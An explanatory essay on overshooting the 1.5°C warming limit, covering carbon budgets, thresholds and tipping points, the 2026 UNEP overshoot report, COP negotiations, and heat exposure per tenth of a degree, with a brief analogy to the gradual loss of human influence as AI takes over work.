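# Temperature overshoot and the view that every increment of warming matters

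## Agreed limits, tipping points, overshoot and human influence

Temperature overshoot is a path on which global warming rises past a stated level and later comes back down to it. Climate policy took up the idea because of the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The world is now close to passing the lower figure. SWP's *Overshoot* (2025), a briefing from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, predicts that this will happen by the early 2030s whatever governments do about emissions in the next few years. Governments can then let temperature settle above 1.5°C, or try to bring it back down by removing carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale.

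A second idea, which developed alongside this one, is that every increment of warming matters. On this view, damage grows with each tenth of a degree, both below and above 1.5°C. In January, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted Samantha Burgess of the European weather centre ECMWF as saying, "1.5 C is not a cliff edge." If each tenth of a degree adds damage, it is unclear what a limit is for once the world has passed it, and how much of the damage would be undone if temperatures fell again. Both questions also apply to the gradual loss of people's influence over their own societies as artificial intelligence takes over more of the work.

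### Measuring a warming level

A warming level is the average temperature of the Earth's surface over about 20 years, minus the average for 1850–1900, the earliest period with good enough records worldwide. The long average filters out natural swings such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that heats the planet for a year or so. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that these swings can push a single year about 0.25°C above or below the underlying level.

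A rule based on single years would have the world crossing 1.5°C in 2024, returning below it in 2025 and very probably crossing it again in 2026, while human-caused warming kept rising. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put 2024 at 1.51°C and 2025 at 1.39°C. They estimate that 2024 was 0.15°C hotter than human activity alone would have made it, while 2025 was almost exactly at the human-caused level. Another strong El Niño followed. The World Meteorological Organization's release *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) gives about 1.47°C for January to September 2026. The European Union's Copernicus service put the chance of a full-year average above 1.5°C at more than 99%, according to 潘 (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

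A drawback of the 20-year average is delay. The figures Forster and colleagues give for the last two decades imply an average of roughly 1.10°C for 2006–2025, but they estimate human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C. An average of past years lags far behind a rising temperature, and one centred on the present needs ten years of data that do not exist yet. The Paris Agreement did not define how to measure warming, so several methods are in use. Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming directly, and at its current rate of increase of 0.27°C a decade, it would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

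### Total emissions and peak warming

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the warming it causes depends on the total that people have ever emitted. The relation is close to a straight line:

warming = constant × cumulative emissions

The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which implies roughly 1.1°C of warming from carbon dioxide by 2019. Methane adds to this warming, but it leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide, so its effect depends more on the recent rate of emission than on the total. Fine particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming.

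Because warming rises linearly with cumulative emissions, a tonne emitted when the world is at 1.4°C adds as much warming as a tonne emitted at 1.6°C, and 1.5°C has no special status in the relation. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes, one year of emissions adds about 0.02°C. This is the physical basis for saying that every tonne counts, but it applies only to temperature. Harm could rise faster than temperature, or in jumps.

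The same equation can be rearranged to give a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen level. Forster and colleagues start from average human-caused warming of 1.24°C over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C before 1.5°C. They set aside 0.10°C for future warming from other pollutants. Dividing the remaining 0.16°C by the constant gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. People have already emitted most of this. Subtracting those emissions and a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost leaves 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying within the limit. That is a little over three years of emissions at the current rate.

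Warming from carbon dioxide follows the total emitted over time, so it continues as long as that total rises. Halving annual emissions halves the rate of this warming but does not stop it. It roughly stops at net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide each year as they emit. Two slow processes then nearly cancel out. The deep ocean is still catching up with the heat already trapped, which raises surface temperature, while oceans and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers it. In *Overshoot*, a review of the research, Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025) allow for up to 0.3°C of further warming or cooling in the half-century after net zero, which is as large as the gap between 1.5°C and a peak of 1.8°C.

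To bring temperature down, people would have to shrink the total through net-negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide each year than they emit. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a fall of 0.1°C would require about 220 billion tonnes of net removal. Using the two ends of the range for the constant gives 160 and 370 billion tonnes, the same likely range that the IPCC (2023) gives in its Synthesis Report. SWP compares the central figure to five years of current emissions. Because only net removal counts, a world that removed 10 billion tonnes a year while still emitting 5 billion would take 44 years to cool by a tenth of a degree.

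The linear relationship between cumulative emissions and temperature is less certain for cooling than for warming. In 2021 the IPCC found only limited evidence that it applies to net-negative emissions, and in 2023 it gave the figure of 220 billion tonnes medium confidence. Reisinger and colleagues expect any difference to be small, and cite modelling in which the same cumulative total led to the same temperature with or without an overshoot. Forster and colleagues are more cautious about large reversals, for which some models show the symmetry weakening. The figure is probably most reliable for the first tenth or two of a degree of cooling.

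### Three things that people call thresholds

People use "threshold" and similar words in public discussion to mean at least three different things. The *Insurance Journal* article that quotes Burgess on the cliff edge also describes 1.5°C as the limit beyond which scientists expect severe impacts, some of them irreversible. A reader could easily conclude that the irreversible impacts begin at 1.5°C.

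An agreed limit is a level of warming that negotiators set by political decision. Evidence about harm informed the choice of 1.5°C, but no physical system has to change abruptly at that level. The temperature can rise above an agreed limit, fall below it and rise above it again without changing the limit.

A tipping point is a property of the system itself. The IPCC defines it as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly, irreversibly or both. Feedback drives the change. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Temperature can fall back below a tipping point, as it can with an agreed limit, but the system may not recover. Such systems often show hysteresis, meaning that they recover only once conditions have gone well below the level at which they changed. A hypothetical forest that turns to grassland at 2°C of warming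 and regrows only below 1°C would not return if warming fell from 2.2°C to 1.5°C. However, if a system takes centuries to change, temperature might fall back before the new state has set in.

A point of no return is the moment after which no realistic action could restore what was lost. By definition, people can cross it only once. If they later restore what was lost, they had not yet passed it, whatever they believed at the time. It depends on people's means as well as on nature, since "realistic" covers money, technology and political will. It can come before a tipping point, if emissions already under way make the tipping unavoidable, or after one, if the system changes slowly enough for a rescue.

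Permanent loss does not require an agreed limit, a tipping point, overshoot or human influence. Cooling does not bring back someone who died in a heatwave at 1.3°C of warming, and Reisinger and colleagues make the same point about extinct species. Sea level has no sharp threshold at 1.5°C, yet the IPCC expects its rise to take centuries to millennia to reverse, even with large net-negative emissions. Much of the harm may therefore remain even if the world brings warming back below an agreed limit.

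### Overshoot and permanent exceedance

In technical use, an overshoot path exceeds a stated warming level and then returns to or below it within a stated time, usually by 2100. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "overshoot", which is to go past a limit whether or not there is a return. A path that passes the level and stays above it is called a permanent exceedance.

Whether a warming path counts as an overshoot depends on the temperature level it is measured against. In an example from Reisinger and colleagues, warming peaks at 1.8°C, then declines and settles just under 1.7°C. This path is an overshoot of 1.7°C but a permanent exceedance of 1.5°C, because temperature never returns to the lower level. The decline from the peak to 1.7°C would take about 220 billion tonnes of net removal if carbon removal alone caused it. Turning the path into an overshoot of 1.5°C would take roughly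 another 440 billion tonnes. A government that promises "a temporary overshoot" therefore commits to very little unless it names the level and the date.

Overshoots also differ in magnitude (how far temperature rises above the level) and duration (how long it stays above it). The IPCC calls an overshoot of 1.5°C limited if temperature exceeds that level by up to about 0.1°C and high if it does so by 0.1°C to 0.3°C, in both cases for up to several decades. It has high confidence that risks grow with both magnitude and duration. Two paths with the same peak can leave different amounts of ice, because ice responds to how long the heat lasts as well as how strong it is.

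Overshooting a warming level does more harm than never passing it. It should do less harm than passing the level and staying above it, although Reisinger and colleagues found little research on how much less.

### Human influence and a danger line

Human influence means people's ability to steer the economy, culture and government through work, spending, voting and other means. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that some of this steering is deliberate, as when people vote or boycott a company, but much of it happens only because economies and states need human labour and thought to run. Disempowerment is a large loss of this influence, whether or not anyone intended it. It can be relative, where people grow richer but decide less and less, or absolute, where people struggle to meet basic needs.

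By analogy with 1.5°C, a society could set a danger line for human influence, a level of loss that it treats as unacceptable. Lost influence would be harder to measure than temperature. Kulveit and colleagues call for work on estimating the degree of disempowerment, and the figures they cite measure only parts of it. One is the share of US national output paid to labour, which has been roughly 60% for over a century. To use an invented number, a society might decide that this share must not fall below 40%. That would be an agreed limit, and an economy at 39% might look much like one at 41%.

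Two questions about climate overshoot also apply to human influence. One is whether a danger line still means anything after society has crossed it, or whether people are then left with nothing to aim at. The other is whether people could regain influence they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that is "effectively irreversible", which implies a point of no return. One reason to take that fear seriously is that people would need influence to win influence back. This problem has no close parallel in the climate, since a machine that removes carbon dioxide works just as well in a hotter world.

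## How the 1.5°C limit became a level to return to

Governments agreed the first limit in climate policy in the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty on which every later climate agreement rests. They undertook to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", and to do so soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to stay secure and economies to keep developing. The treaty gave no figure for this level and no maximum temperature, so later negotiators had to decide how much interference was dangerous.

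### From dangerous interference to 2°C and 1.5°C

The 2°C limit came from advisers and ministers working outside the UN climate treaty. In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change took the warmest global average temperature of the recent geological past, about 16.1°C, and added half a degree, a margin it thought people and ecosystems could tolerate. The climate record did not determine the size of that margin. The resulting ceiling was roughly 2°C above the pre-industrial average. The European Union's environment ministers adopted 2°C as their goal in 1996, and the UN climate conference in Cancún wrote it into a formal decision in 2010.

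Small island states and many of the poorest countries thought 2°C was too high and pressed for 1.5°C. In Cancún they secured a review of the goal, which ended in 2015 with a report on two years of talks between scientists and negotiators. The report recommended treating 2°C as a limit to defend and keeping warming as far below it as possible. It rejected the idea of 2°C as a guardrail, which implied that any warming below that level was safe. So the view that every increment matters was already part of the negotiations when governments met in Paris.

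The Paris Agreement includes both limits in one sentence, which calls for "holding" warming to well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The sentence gives no date. It could mean that warming should never exceed 1.5°C, or that warming should end up at 1.5°C but may exceed it for a time, as long as it stays well below 2°C.

Reisinger and colleagues argue in their review that this kind of ambiguity suited governments. The island states had the 1.5°C limit in a treaty, and the large emitters had not promised to stay under it every year. No government had to acknowledge publicly that warming would probably exceed it.

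### Pathways that exceeded 1.5°C and still counted

Long before the Paris Agreement, modellers had studied paths that rise above a target and then return to it. In their 1996 paper *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued that, of the many emission paths leading to the same concentration of carbon dioxide, those with later cuts cost less. Owners can run existing power stations to the end of their working lives, technology improves in the meantime, and money not yet spent can earn a return. Their lowest target was 350 parts per million. The air already held about 360, so any path to that target had to approach it from above.

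In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (2005), Stephen Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea compared the risks of paths that approached a greenhouse gas concentration from below with those of paths that exceeded it first. In their model, both led to the same warming in the very long run, but the overshooting paths were considerably more likely to pass a dangerous temperature threshold on the way. They measured how far the temperature rose above the threshold at its peak, and they added up the excess over all the years it lasted, in degree-years. Climate negotiators now speak of the magnitude and duration of overshoot, which closely resemble these two measures.

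Overshoot entered mainstream policy advice through the special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, which governments had asked the IPCC to write when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The report, published in 2018, drew on 90 scenarios in which warming was at or below 1.5°C in 2100, and sorted them by whether, and by how much, warming exceeded 1.5°C before then.

| IPCC category, 2018 | Warming before 2100 | Scenarios |
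|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C | Stays below 1.5°C throughout, with at least even odds | 9 |
| Limited overshoot | Passes 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C, then returns | 44 |
| Higher overshoot | Passes 1.5°C by roughly 0.1°C to 0.4°C, then returns | 37 |

For its summary, the IPCC merged the top two rows into one category, pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot". Warming exceeds 1.5°C in about five out of six of the category's 53 scenarios. The report's best-known figures come from this group. They are a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of about 45% between 2010 and 2030, and net zero around 2050.

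A pathway could exceed 1.5°C and still count as keeping to the limit because the decisive test applied to the year 2100. Under the categories the IPCC revised in 2022, a pathway was labelled "limit warming to 1.5°C" with "no or limited overshoot" if it had a better than even chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100 and no more than a 67% chance of exceeding that level before then. The typical pathway in this group peaked at about 1.6°C. The IPCC used "return" instead of "limit" only for the high-overshoot group.

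The grouping could be defended scientifically, because a tenth of a degree is small compared with the uncertainty in how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and nine scenarios are few to generalise from. But a government could describe its target as consistent with 1.5°C while relying on a pathway that went above it, and few voters would have known. Peters (2026), a climate scientist at the CICERO research centre in Oslo, wrote that since 2015 there has not really been a route to 1.5°C without overshoot. He added that the few scenarios that once avoided it "now involve time travel", because their emission cuts should already have happened.

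### UNEP's report of September 2026

For several years, officials' language lagged behind the scenarios. In 2023, 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Overshooting 1.5°C is fast becoming inevitable* was already urging governments to minimise the magnitude and duration of overshoot, and warning that risks grow with every increment. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) said in November 2025 that the world would pass 1.5°C within the next decade, according to Live Science's *It's official*. On 2 September 2026, UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, a 141-page report on what to do about it. According to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, this was the first time UNEP had called staying below 1.5°C impossible rather than unlikely.

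UNEP expects warming to cross 1.5°C within the next few years, based on a remaining carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes. Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports that the only path UNEP found within that budget would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031. A straight-line fall from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over six years would total 126 billion tonnes, just within the budget. It would mean closing nearly every coal plant, oil refinery and gas boiler in the world within about five years.

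How far warming goes beyond 1.5°C depends on which promises governments keep. Under current policies, it reaches 2.6°C by 2100. In UNEP's most optimistic scenario, it peaks at about 1.8°C around the middle of the century. As Anderson explains, this scenario assumes that every country fully carries out its national climate plan and meets its net-zero pledge, which would roughly halve global emissions by 2035. Warming peaks above 2°C in most of the other scenarios, according to *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot*, a summary from IIASA, one of the research institutes that contributed.

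The best case looks fragile. In *Dangerous overshoot of 1.5°C warming threshold must be limited*, McNally cites a finding from the report's opening chapter, led by Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London, that governments are only weakly carrying out even their existing pledges. From 1.4°C, at the present rate of 0.27°C a decade, warming would reach 1.8°C in about 15 years, so the rate must start falling soon for warming to peak at that level in mid-century. Peters, who puts today's warming nearer to 1.5°C and the rate at about 0.3°C a decade, doubts that a peak below 1.8°C is still possible.

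UNEP recommends a pathway of "overshoot, peak and decline". Governments would immediately cut emissions, including methane, to keep the peak low, then move to net-negative emissions to bring temperature down. Throughout, they would adapt to the damage they could no longer prevent. UNEP says the policy challenge "has shifted from avoiding overshoot to navigating it", as quoted in Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years'* (2026). It keeps 1.5°C as the "central benchmark for climate ambition". Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, wrote in the foreword that the goal "must now be approached from above".

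Temperatures would fall much more slowly than they rose. UNEP estimates that a decade of warming at the current rate could take 50 years to reverse, even on optimistic assumptions. At that pace, cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take about 55 years, so if warming peaked at 1.8°C in 2050, it would return to 1.5°C in about 2105. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) gives a similar result, with warming in the most optimistic scenario down to perhaps 1.6°C by the end of the century. Scientists usually count a path as an overshoot only if warming returns to the limit by 2100, so UNEP's best case may not count as an overshoot of 1.5°C.

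This slowness explains why UNEP's director said at the launch that the first priority was to lower the peak and the second was to shorten the time above 1.5°C, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit*. Rogelj told Borenstein that every five years of delay in cutting emissions adds at least a tenth of a degree to the peak. UNEP estimates that five years of warming at today's rate would take 25 years to undo. It also doubts that carbon removal can lower temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century, and believes removal can contribute credibly to a return to 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C.

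### Apathy or realism

The sharpest criticism came from Climate Analytics, a research institute that has long supported small island states in the negotiations. In the institute's *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), its chief executive, Bill Hare, praised UNEP's description of the trouble the world is in but said the report did "a poor job of showing us that there is a way out". The institute found one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels and no mention of the effort that more than 50 countries had begun at the previous year's climate conference to plan a transition away from them. It also complained that UNEP sidelined studies in which many sectors of the economy cut their own emissions to zero rather than relying on removals to offset what is left.

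Others shared parts of this complaint. Dyke (2026), in *Overshoot should mark the end of the road for supposed 'policy relevance'*, called much of the report excellent but regretted that UNEP did not explain how the world got into this position, including banks' role. The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL, 2026) insisted that governments have a legal duty to phase out fossil fuels and should not gamble on carbon removal. Peters thought the report was good but perhaps ten years late, and was surprised that it focused so little on emissions cuts in the next few years.

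Defenders of the report deny that it gives up the 1.5°C goal. Andy Reisinger, who led its chapter on cutting emissions and is first author of the 2025 review of overshoot, commented on publication day in Science Media Centre's *Our 'best remaining' climate strategy*. He called the report a wake-up call for governments and industry, and said it gave them no reason to abandon 1.5°C. He wrote that the long-term aim is still to return to 1.5°C, and that reaching net-zero carbon dioxide by mid-century would halt warming as close to that level as is still possible. The American campaign group NRDC took the same position in *UN Overshoot Report is a Rallying Cry, Not a Death Knell* (2026).

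Hare accepts that the world will pass 1.5°C and wants warming brought back down to that level. His complaint is about how to do that, so these defences do not quite answer it. The evidence supports him on the narrow point of fossil fuels, since Anderson also found them mentioned only once, and in passing, in nearly 150 pages. UNEP does ask for rapid emission cuts and warns against building more power stations and transport that depend on fossil fuels. The remedy is therefore there in substance, though a finance minister looking for a specific recommendation might miss it.

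Hare and UNEP also differ over how good the best case is. Climate Analytics maintains that if governments act with the highest possible ambition, they can halt warming by mid-century and bring it well below 1.5°C by 2100, a much better outcome than 1.6°C and still falling. Most of the gap arises because UNEP's 1.8°C peak assumes that governments keep the promises they have already made, whereas Climate Analytics asks what they could achieve if they promised more. Readers who take 1.8°C for a physical minimum will underestimate what governments can still achieve, which is probably the strongest ground for the worry about apathy. Treating the Climate Analytics scenario as a forecast would lead them to expect too much. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford University, told Borenstein that overshoot followed by return is the best hope but not a likely one.

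Peters's comments point to some common ground. Whether warming peaks at 1.5°C, 1.8°C or 2°C, governments need to cut emissions as fast as possible towards net zero in the next few years. Treating 1.5°C as a level to return to rather than a ceiling doesn't change what they should do about coal plants this decade. It matters a great deal after net zero, though, because governments that have dropped 1.5°C altogether have no reason to go on to net-negative emissions.

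### The texts from Belém and Antalya

Governments had begun to use the word "overshoot" ten months before UNEP's report. At COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, they adopted the "global mutirão" decision, named after a Brazilian term for communal work. OGN News called it the first COP text to acknowledge that an overshoot of 1.5°C is likely. In the decision, governments kept the aim of holding 1.5°C "within reach", described the remaining carbon budget as small and shrinking fast, and resolved to limit the size and length of any overshoot.

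A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, the Turkish and Australian presidency tried to go further. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft dated 19 November, expresses deep concern that peak warming "is projected to exceed 1.5°C". It refers to the damage from "1.5°C overshoot and every increment of warming above current levels", combining two ideas that scientists had discussed together since at least 2023. It also reaffirms the resolve to limit warming to 1.5°C and to limit "both the magnitude and duration of any temperature overshoot".

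The phrase "above current levels" means that harm is counted from today's 1.4°C, so the tenth of a degree below the 1.5°C limit matters as well as those above it. The draft is less definite about returning to 1.5°C. Limiting the duration of an overshoot implies a return, but the overshoot paragraphs contain no date for it, no maximum peak and no commitment to net-negative emissions. Governments would instead have held a high-level dialogue on the science and implications of overshoot at the following year's session. The draft also associates warming of about 2.6°C with full implementation of national climate plans, whereas UNEP expects that much from the policies now in force.

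Governments never adopted the pact, which collapsed on 22 November after the presidency released new versions in the early hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, and that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Writing for the Third World Network, which speaks for developing countries' interests, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on fossil-fuel language that more than 100 developing countries did not support. Both accounts attribute the failure to disputes over fossil fuels and money, and neither describes a dispute over overshoot. The planned dialogue was part of the pact and was not adopted either, and the Belém decision remains the latest cover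 text in which governments have agreed how to describe exceeding 1.5°C.

Governments can apparently agree that the world will pass 1.5°C and that it should not go far beyond that level or stay above it for long, but they still cannot agree to name the fuels responsible. Hare and Anderson noticed the same gap in UNEP's report.

### What the limit does after the crossing

An agreed temperature limit can still apply after it is exceeded, just as a speed limit still applies to a driver who is breaking it, because its meaning never depended on an abrupt change at 1.5°C. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and officials who studied the problem in 2023, described the limit as signalling the point beyond which governments consider the risks unacceptable. Crossing it does not make those risks acceptable, and UNEP warned against interpreting exceedance of 1.5°C as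 "safe or acceptable".

Once warming has passed 1.5°C, the limit is most useful as a level to return to. From a peak of 1.8°C, returning to 1.5°C takes three times as much net carbon dioxide removal as returning to 1.7°C. Without a stated level, nobody could work out how much removal to plan for, how long it would take or what share each country was responsible for. Ernesto Rodríguez, president of the Spanish Meteorological Association, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UNEP report on overshooting 1.5C* that the long-term target has not changed, only the direction from which the world approaches it.

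The limit is also the baseline from which people measure the overshoot. Schneider and Mastrandrea's degree-years show how much depends on it. If temperature rises and falls in straight lines, then

degree-years = ½ × magnitude × duration

Sam Dean, chief scientist for future climate at Earth Sciences New Zealand, describes a pathway in UNEP's report that peaks at 1.7°C and spends 70 years above 1.5°C. The overshoot has a magnitude of 0.2°C and totals 7 degree-years. If governments raised the limit to 1.6°C, the same pathway would exceed it by at most 0.1°C over 35 years, for a total of 1.75 degree-years. The measured overshoot would fall by three quarters with no change in actual warming. A promise to limit the magnitude and duration of overshoot therefore depends on keeping the limit fixed.

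The third use is legal, and it became clearer in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another on climate change. The Paris sentence contains two numbers, but under the law of treaties, later agreements between the parties can settle how to read an earlier text, and at conferences after Paris governments had repeatedly resolved to pursue 1.5°C. The court concluded that 1.5°C had become their "primary temperature goal". It also held that each national climate plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and that together the plans must be capable of achieving the goal. A state that fails to control emissions, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil-fuel production, may be committing a wrongful act.

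An advisory opinion does not bind states, but national courts and negotiators can rely on it. This one describes a standard of conduct, under which judges would ask whether a state had done what it could with the means it had. On that reasoning, passing 1.5°C does not release states from their duties or, by itself, put them in breach. The opinion does not divide the work of returning to 1.5°C among countries. UNEP wants those with the greatest historical responsibility and capability to act hardest and fastest, and many advanced economies would have to go beyond net zero, which Anderson expects to cause conflict in the negotiations.

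### The case against limits and deadlines

Some critics wanted to abandon temperature limits long before the world reached one. In 2014 David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a physicist, argued in a *Nature* article titled *Ditch the 2°C warming goal* that the goal was effectively unachievable. They said it let politicians appear to be acting, because it sounded firm but lay in the future. They also considered average surface temperature a poor measure of the planet's health, since it had risen little for about 16 years while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They proposed tracking a set of "vital signs" instead, including carbon dioxide concentration, ocean heat content and high-latitude temperatures.

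Their objection to using temperature as the gauge is stronger now that governments talk about returning to 1.5°C. Surface temperature could fall back to that level while the sea kept rising for centuries, and anyone watching only temperature would think the problem was solved. But a list of vital signs includes no level that governments have accepted as too high unless they negotiate one for each sign, and the court could hardly have found a primary goal in such a list. The vital signs make more sense as a supplement to the 1.5°C limit than as a replacement.

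Their political objection is harder to answer, and overshoot strengthens it. When 1.5°C was a ceiling, governments could visibly fail to stay below it, and they are about to. A promise to return to 1.5°C by 2100 cannot visibly fail for another seven decades, by which time everyone who made it will be out of office. Until then, a government can say that the decline is still to come. The IPCC's category of limited overshoot had the same weakness on a small scale, since a pathway could exceed the limit and keep its label because modellers expected temperatures to fall decades later.

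After the IPCC's special report, campaigners and journalists turned its figures for 2030 into a slogan that the world had 12 years left to avert catastrophe. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues objected that the science contains no such deadline. They feared that when the time ran out, people might conclude that it was too late to act or that the scientists had raised a false alarm. They also warned that an atmosphere of emergency could make drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, look justified. They called on the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

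Their argument is strong against deadlines but weaker against limits, because temperature can fall back to a limit after exceeding it, whereas a missed date cannot recur. But the public heard 1.5°C as a deadline. If people have learned that the carbon budget is about to run out and that catastrophe lies beyond the limit, they will think the matter is over when they hear that the limit can no longer be kept, whatever UNEP writes about approaching the goal from above. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist at the University of Victoria who did not work on the report, was addressing this misunderstanding when he told Borenstein that 1.5°C is not a "magical climate cliff".

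The increment view protects against fatalism because it gives people a reason to act at any temperature. On its own, though, it provides no standard for judging when they have done too little, since 1.9°C is always better than 2°C and worse than 1.8°C. A level to return to provides that standard, but the return is at least 70 years away. Peak warming could be judged sooner, since in UNEP's best case it comes around 2050. Governments have already agreed in the Paris Agreement to an upper bound on the peak, "well below 2°C", but they have never specified how far below 2°C that is.

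## Extreme heat and the harm done by each tenth of a degree

Extreme heat is the simplest example of harm that grows with every increment of warming. It responds to a rise in global temperature within years, without changing suddenly at 1.5°C. Proponents of the increment view usually cite the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, which Allan, Arias and colleagues drafted: "With every additional increment of global warming, changes in extremes continue to become larger." The Antalya draft echoed that wording, and journalists have adopted it too, as in Sommer (2026), *Why even a fraction of a degree can escalate climate change impacts*.

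### How often extreme heat occurs

For each place on land, the IPCC took the daily maximum temperature that was exceeded about once in 50 years in the climate of 1850–1900. It then counted how often climate models exceed that same temperature in a warmer world. The last column below shows the increase in frequency from the row above for each tenth of a degree of warming.

| Warming level | Events per 50 years (model range) | Extra heat in the event | Added events per 0.1°C |
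|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1900 | 1 | – | – |
| 1°C | 4.8 (2.3–6.4) | 1.2°C | 0.4 |
| 1.5°C | 8.6 (4.3–10.7) | 2.0°C | 0.8 |
| 2°C | 13.9 (6.9–16.6) | 2.7°C | 1.1 |
| 4°C | 39.2 (27.0–41.4) | 5.3°C | 1.3 |

Someone born in the nineteenth century might have experienced an extremely hot day of this kind only once or twice in a lifetime. At 1.5°C of warming, a day that hot occurs about every six years, and at 4°C it occurs in almost four years out of five.

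The event's temperature rises roughly linearly, by a little over a tenth of a degree for each tenth of a degree of global warming, but its frequency rises faster than linearly. Temperatures follow something like a bell curve, with rare hot days far out in the thin tail. When the whole curve shifts towards heat, a fixed temperature in the tail falls in a thicker part of it. The rarer the event was to begin with, the greater the percentage increase in its frequency.

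The acceleration cannot go on forever, because the IPCC counts the years in which an event occurs, and the event can't occur in more than every year. The less extreme event it tracks, a hot day that used to come once in ten years, occurs in 5.6 years out of ten at 2°C and in 9.4 at 4°C. Each tenth of a degree between those levels adds fewer events than it did between 1.5°C and 2°C, although the heat keeps getting worse. So whether the next tenth does more harm than the last depends partly on what people count.

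Allan and colleagues call the changes in extreme heat "clearly discernible" for every additional half a degree of warming, but do not say this of a tenth. Going from 1.5°C to 1.6°C would add about one event in 50 years at a typical place, which nobody living there could distinguish from chance. The argument for counting tenths is that the risk almost certainly rises smoothly between the measured points, and that a small change in the odds applies to billions of people.

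### People living in unprecedented heat

Lenton, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023), estimated how many people could be exposed to unprecedented heat. They started from the human climate niche, the range of climates in which people have historically lived in large numbers. Population density peaks at a yearly average temperature of about 12°C, with a smaller peak near 27°C, mostly in the monsoon lands of South Asia. In the climate of 1960–1990, only 12 million people, 0.3% of the 1980 population, lived in places with a yearly average of 29°C or more, so the researchers used that threshold to define unprecedented heat.

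Where the temperature averages 29°C over the whole year, nights and winters included, it passes 40°C on more than 75 days in a typical year.

To separate the effect of warming from that of population growth, Lenton and colleagues fixed the world's population at 9.5 billion and changed only the climate, using eight climate models. At 2.7°C of warming, 2.1 billion people would live in unprecedented heat, compared with 0.4 billion at 1.5°C. The number rises almost linearly with temperature, by 410 million people for each 0.3°C. Lenton put the increase at about 140 million people for each tenth of a degree in a University of Exeter release that Sonnenseite (2023) republished.

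If 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause a tenth of a degree of warming, roughly 1,600 tonnes expose one more person to unprecedented heat. A single year of emissions at the 2025 rate therefore exposes more than 25 million more people. Lenton and colleagues calculate that the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average people alive today, or of 1.2 average Americans, expose one future person to such heat.

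The figure of 140 million depends on the assumed population. The slopes Lenton and colleagues give for other population sizes imply about 80 million people per tenth of a degree in a world of 6.9 billion, and about 190 million in a world of 11.1 billion. The cut-off at 29°C is also a convention. The total rises by a town's whole population when the town warms from 28.9°C to 29°C, though its residents' lives have barely changed, but it does not rise when a town warms from 30°C to 31°C.

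Living in unprecedented heat also doesn't necessarily mean dying of it or having to move. Lenton and colleagues assume that the niche stays fixed, and doubt that technology can widen it much, because people depend on crops and livestock with similar limits. This assumption is more plausible for a subsistence farmer than for an office worker with air conditioning. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research quantifying the impact of increased average temperature*, called the approach innovative but thought the article raised many more questions than it answered. The estimate is best read as the number of people who would have to adapt to conditions that almost no large population has lived in.

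### A curve with no safe point

Economists try to combine heat with other kinds of harm in a damage curve, which gives the world's total loss in a year at each warming level. A common form is

D = aT²

where D is the damage, T is the warming level and a is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling the warming quadruples the damage. The cost of one more tenth of a degree is the difference between two points on the curve. From 1.5°C to 1.6°C, for example, it is a × (1.6² − 1.5²), or a × (2.56 − 2.25).

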